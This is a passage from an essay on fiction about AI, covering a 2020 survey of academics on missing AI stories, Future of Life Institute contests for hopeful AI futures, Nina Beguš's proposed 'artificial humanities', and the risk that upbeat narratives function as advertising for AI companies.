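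Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 academics in the summer of 2020 which stories about AI were missing. One said that the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". Over half wanted more stories about AI in art and creative work. Others mentioned farms, factories and sorting post, but admitted that these would be "boring stories". Some suggestions were more promising as stories. For example, one academic with very poor eyesight was waiting impatiently for driverless cars, but had a partner who hated the idea.

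The academics also wanted stories to be realistic, but their idea of realism is now out of date. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said the same of human-level AI. Another insisted that no existing system could do "anything like what most humans can do". A film made to their specifications in 2020 would have shown narrow programs that water lawns and sort parcels, and would have prepared its audience for ChatGPT less well than *Her* did. Anyone who commissions realistic fiction about AI has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time it comes out.

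Chubb and her colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about stories, not the stories themselves. The experts most often named *The Terminator* and HAL as the fiction that shapes public opinion, but Noessel's list of films and series includes plenty of helpful machines. Some of the missing stories may already exist but be less famous.

### Contests for hopeful futures

The Future of Life Institute has gone further and paid for new stories. In its Worldbuilding Competition, described in Scientific American, teams invent futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, digital nations have no territory. The institute also helped to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for hopeful television scripts. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and a murder upsets the residents. The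 use of a murder in a hopeful story supports the Royal Society's point about dull utopias.

Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's programme on the future, argues that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. The students in Budapest could describe disasters in detail but good futures only vaguely, which gives her argument some support. But it isn't clear that the contests have changed what anyone outside them imagines. Nobody seems to have tested the entries on an audience, and a competition script reaches far fewer people than *The Terminator*.

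Nina Beguš, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a field called the "artificial humanities", in which scholars would use fiction and philosophy to think about what AI could become. She asks for fiction that considers "machines for what they are" and imagines what their own kind of intelligence and creativity could be. Since fiction doesn't have to match existing technology, she sees it as a place for public experiment. Her proposal is easier to defend than a call for hope, because a writer could follow it and still give the story a terrible ending. It addresses a common error, the assumption that an intelligent machine must resemble a person, without telling the audience how to feel about AI.

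### When hope is advertising

A story can make people like AI more without making their beliefs about it more accurate. A company selling androids would welcome the story that made museum visitors more eager to get a Telenoid.

The Royal Society's press release for its 2018 report gave this kind of reason for wanting more varied stories: "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Whether the public should have that confidence depends on the technology and who controls it, not on how varied the films are. The report itself is more careful, calling attempts to control public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable" and warning against stories that promise too much as well as those that frighten people.

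Funding is another reason for caution. A footnote in the report discloses that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supported two of the public discussion projects it describes, including the society's own lecture series. That doesn't make the projects dishonest, but a laboratory with products to sell has an interest in what the public concludes. The Future of Life Institute is harder to suspect of promoting AI, since it spends much of its time warning people about it. Still, Scientific American describes the institute's free worldbuilding course as training in "hope rather than doom", which are attitudes towards AI rather than facts about it.

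Frightening stories can be useful, too. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that public fear of nuclear power had helped make engineers take safety seriously. If a campaign for happier films about AI succeeded completely, it might remove some of the pressure on AI companies to do the same.

The report also suggested bringing researchers and members of the public together to talk, and letting the participants come up with their own stories. In the discussions held by 2018, people wanted to know what a particular use of AI was for, who would benefit and why anyone needed it, and films with more positive portrayals of robots would not have answered those questions.
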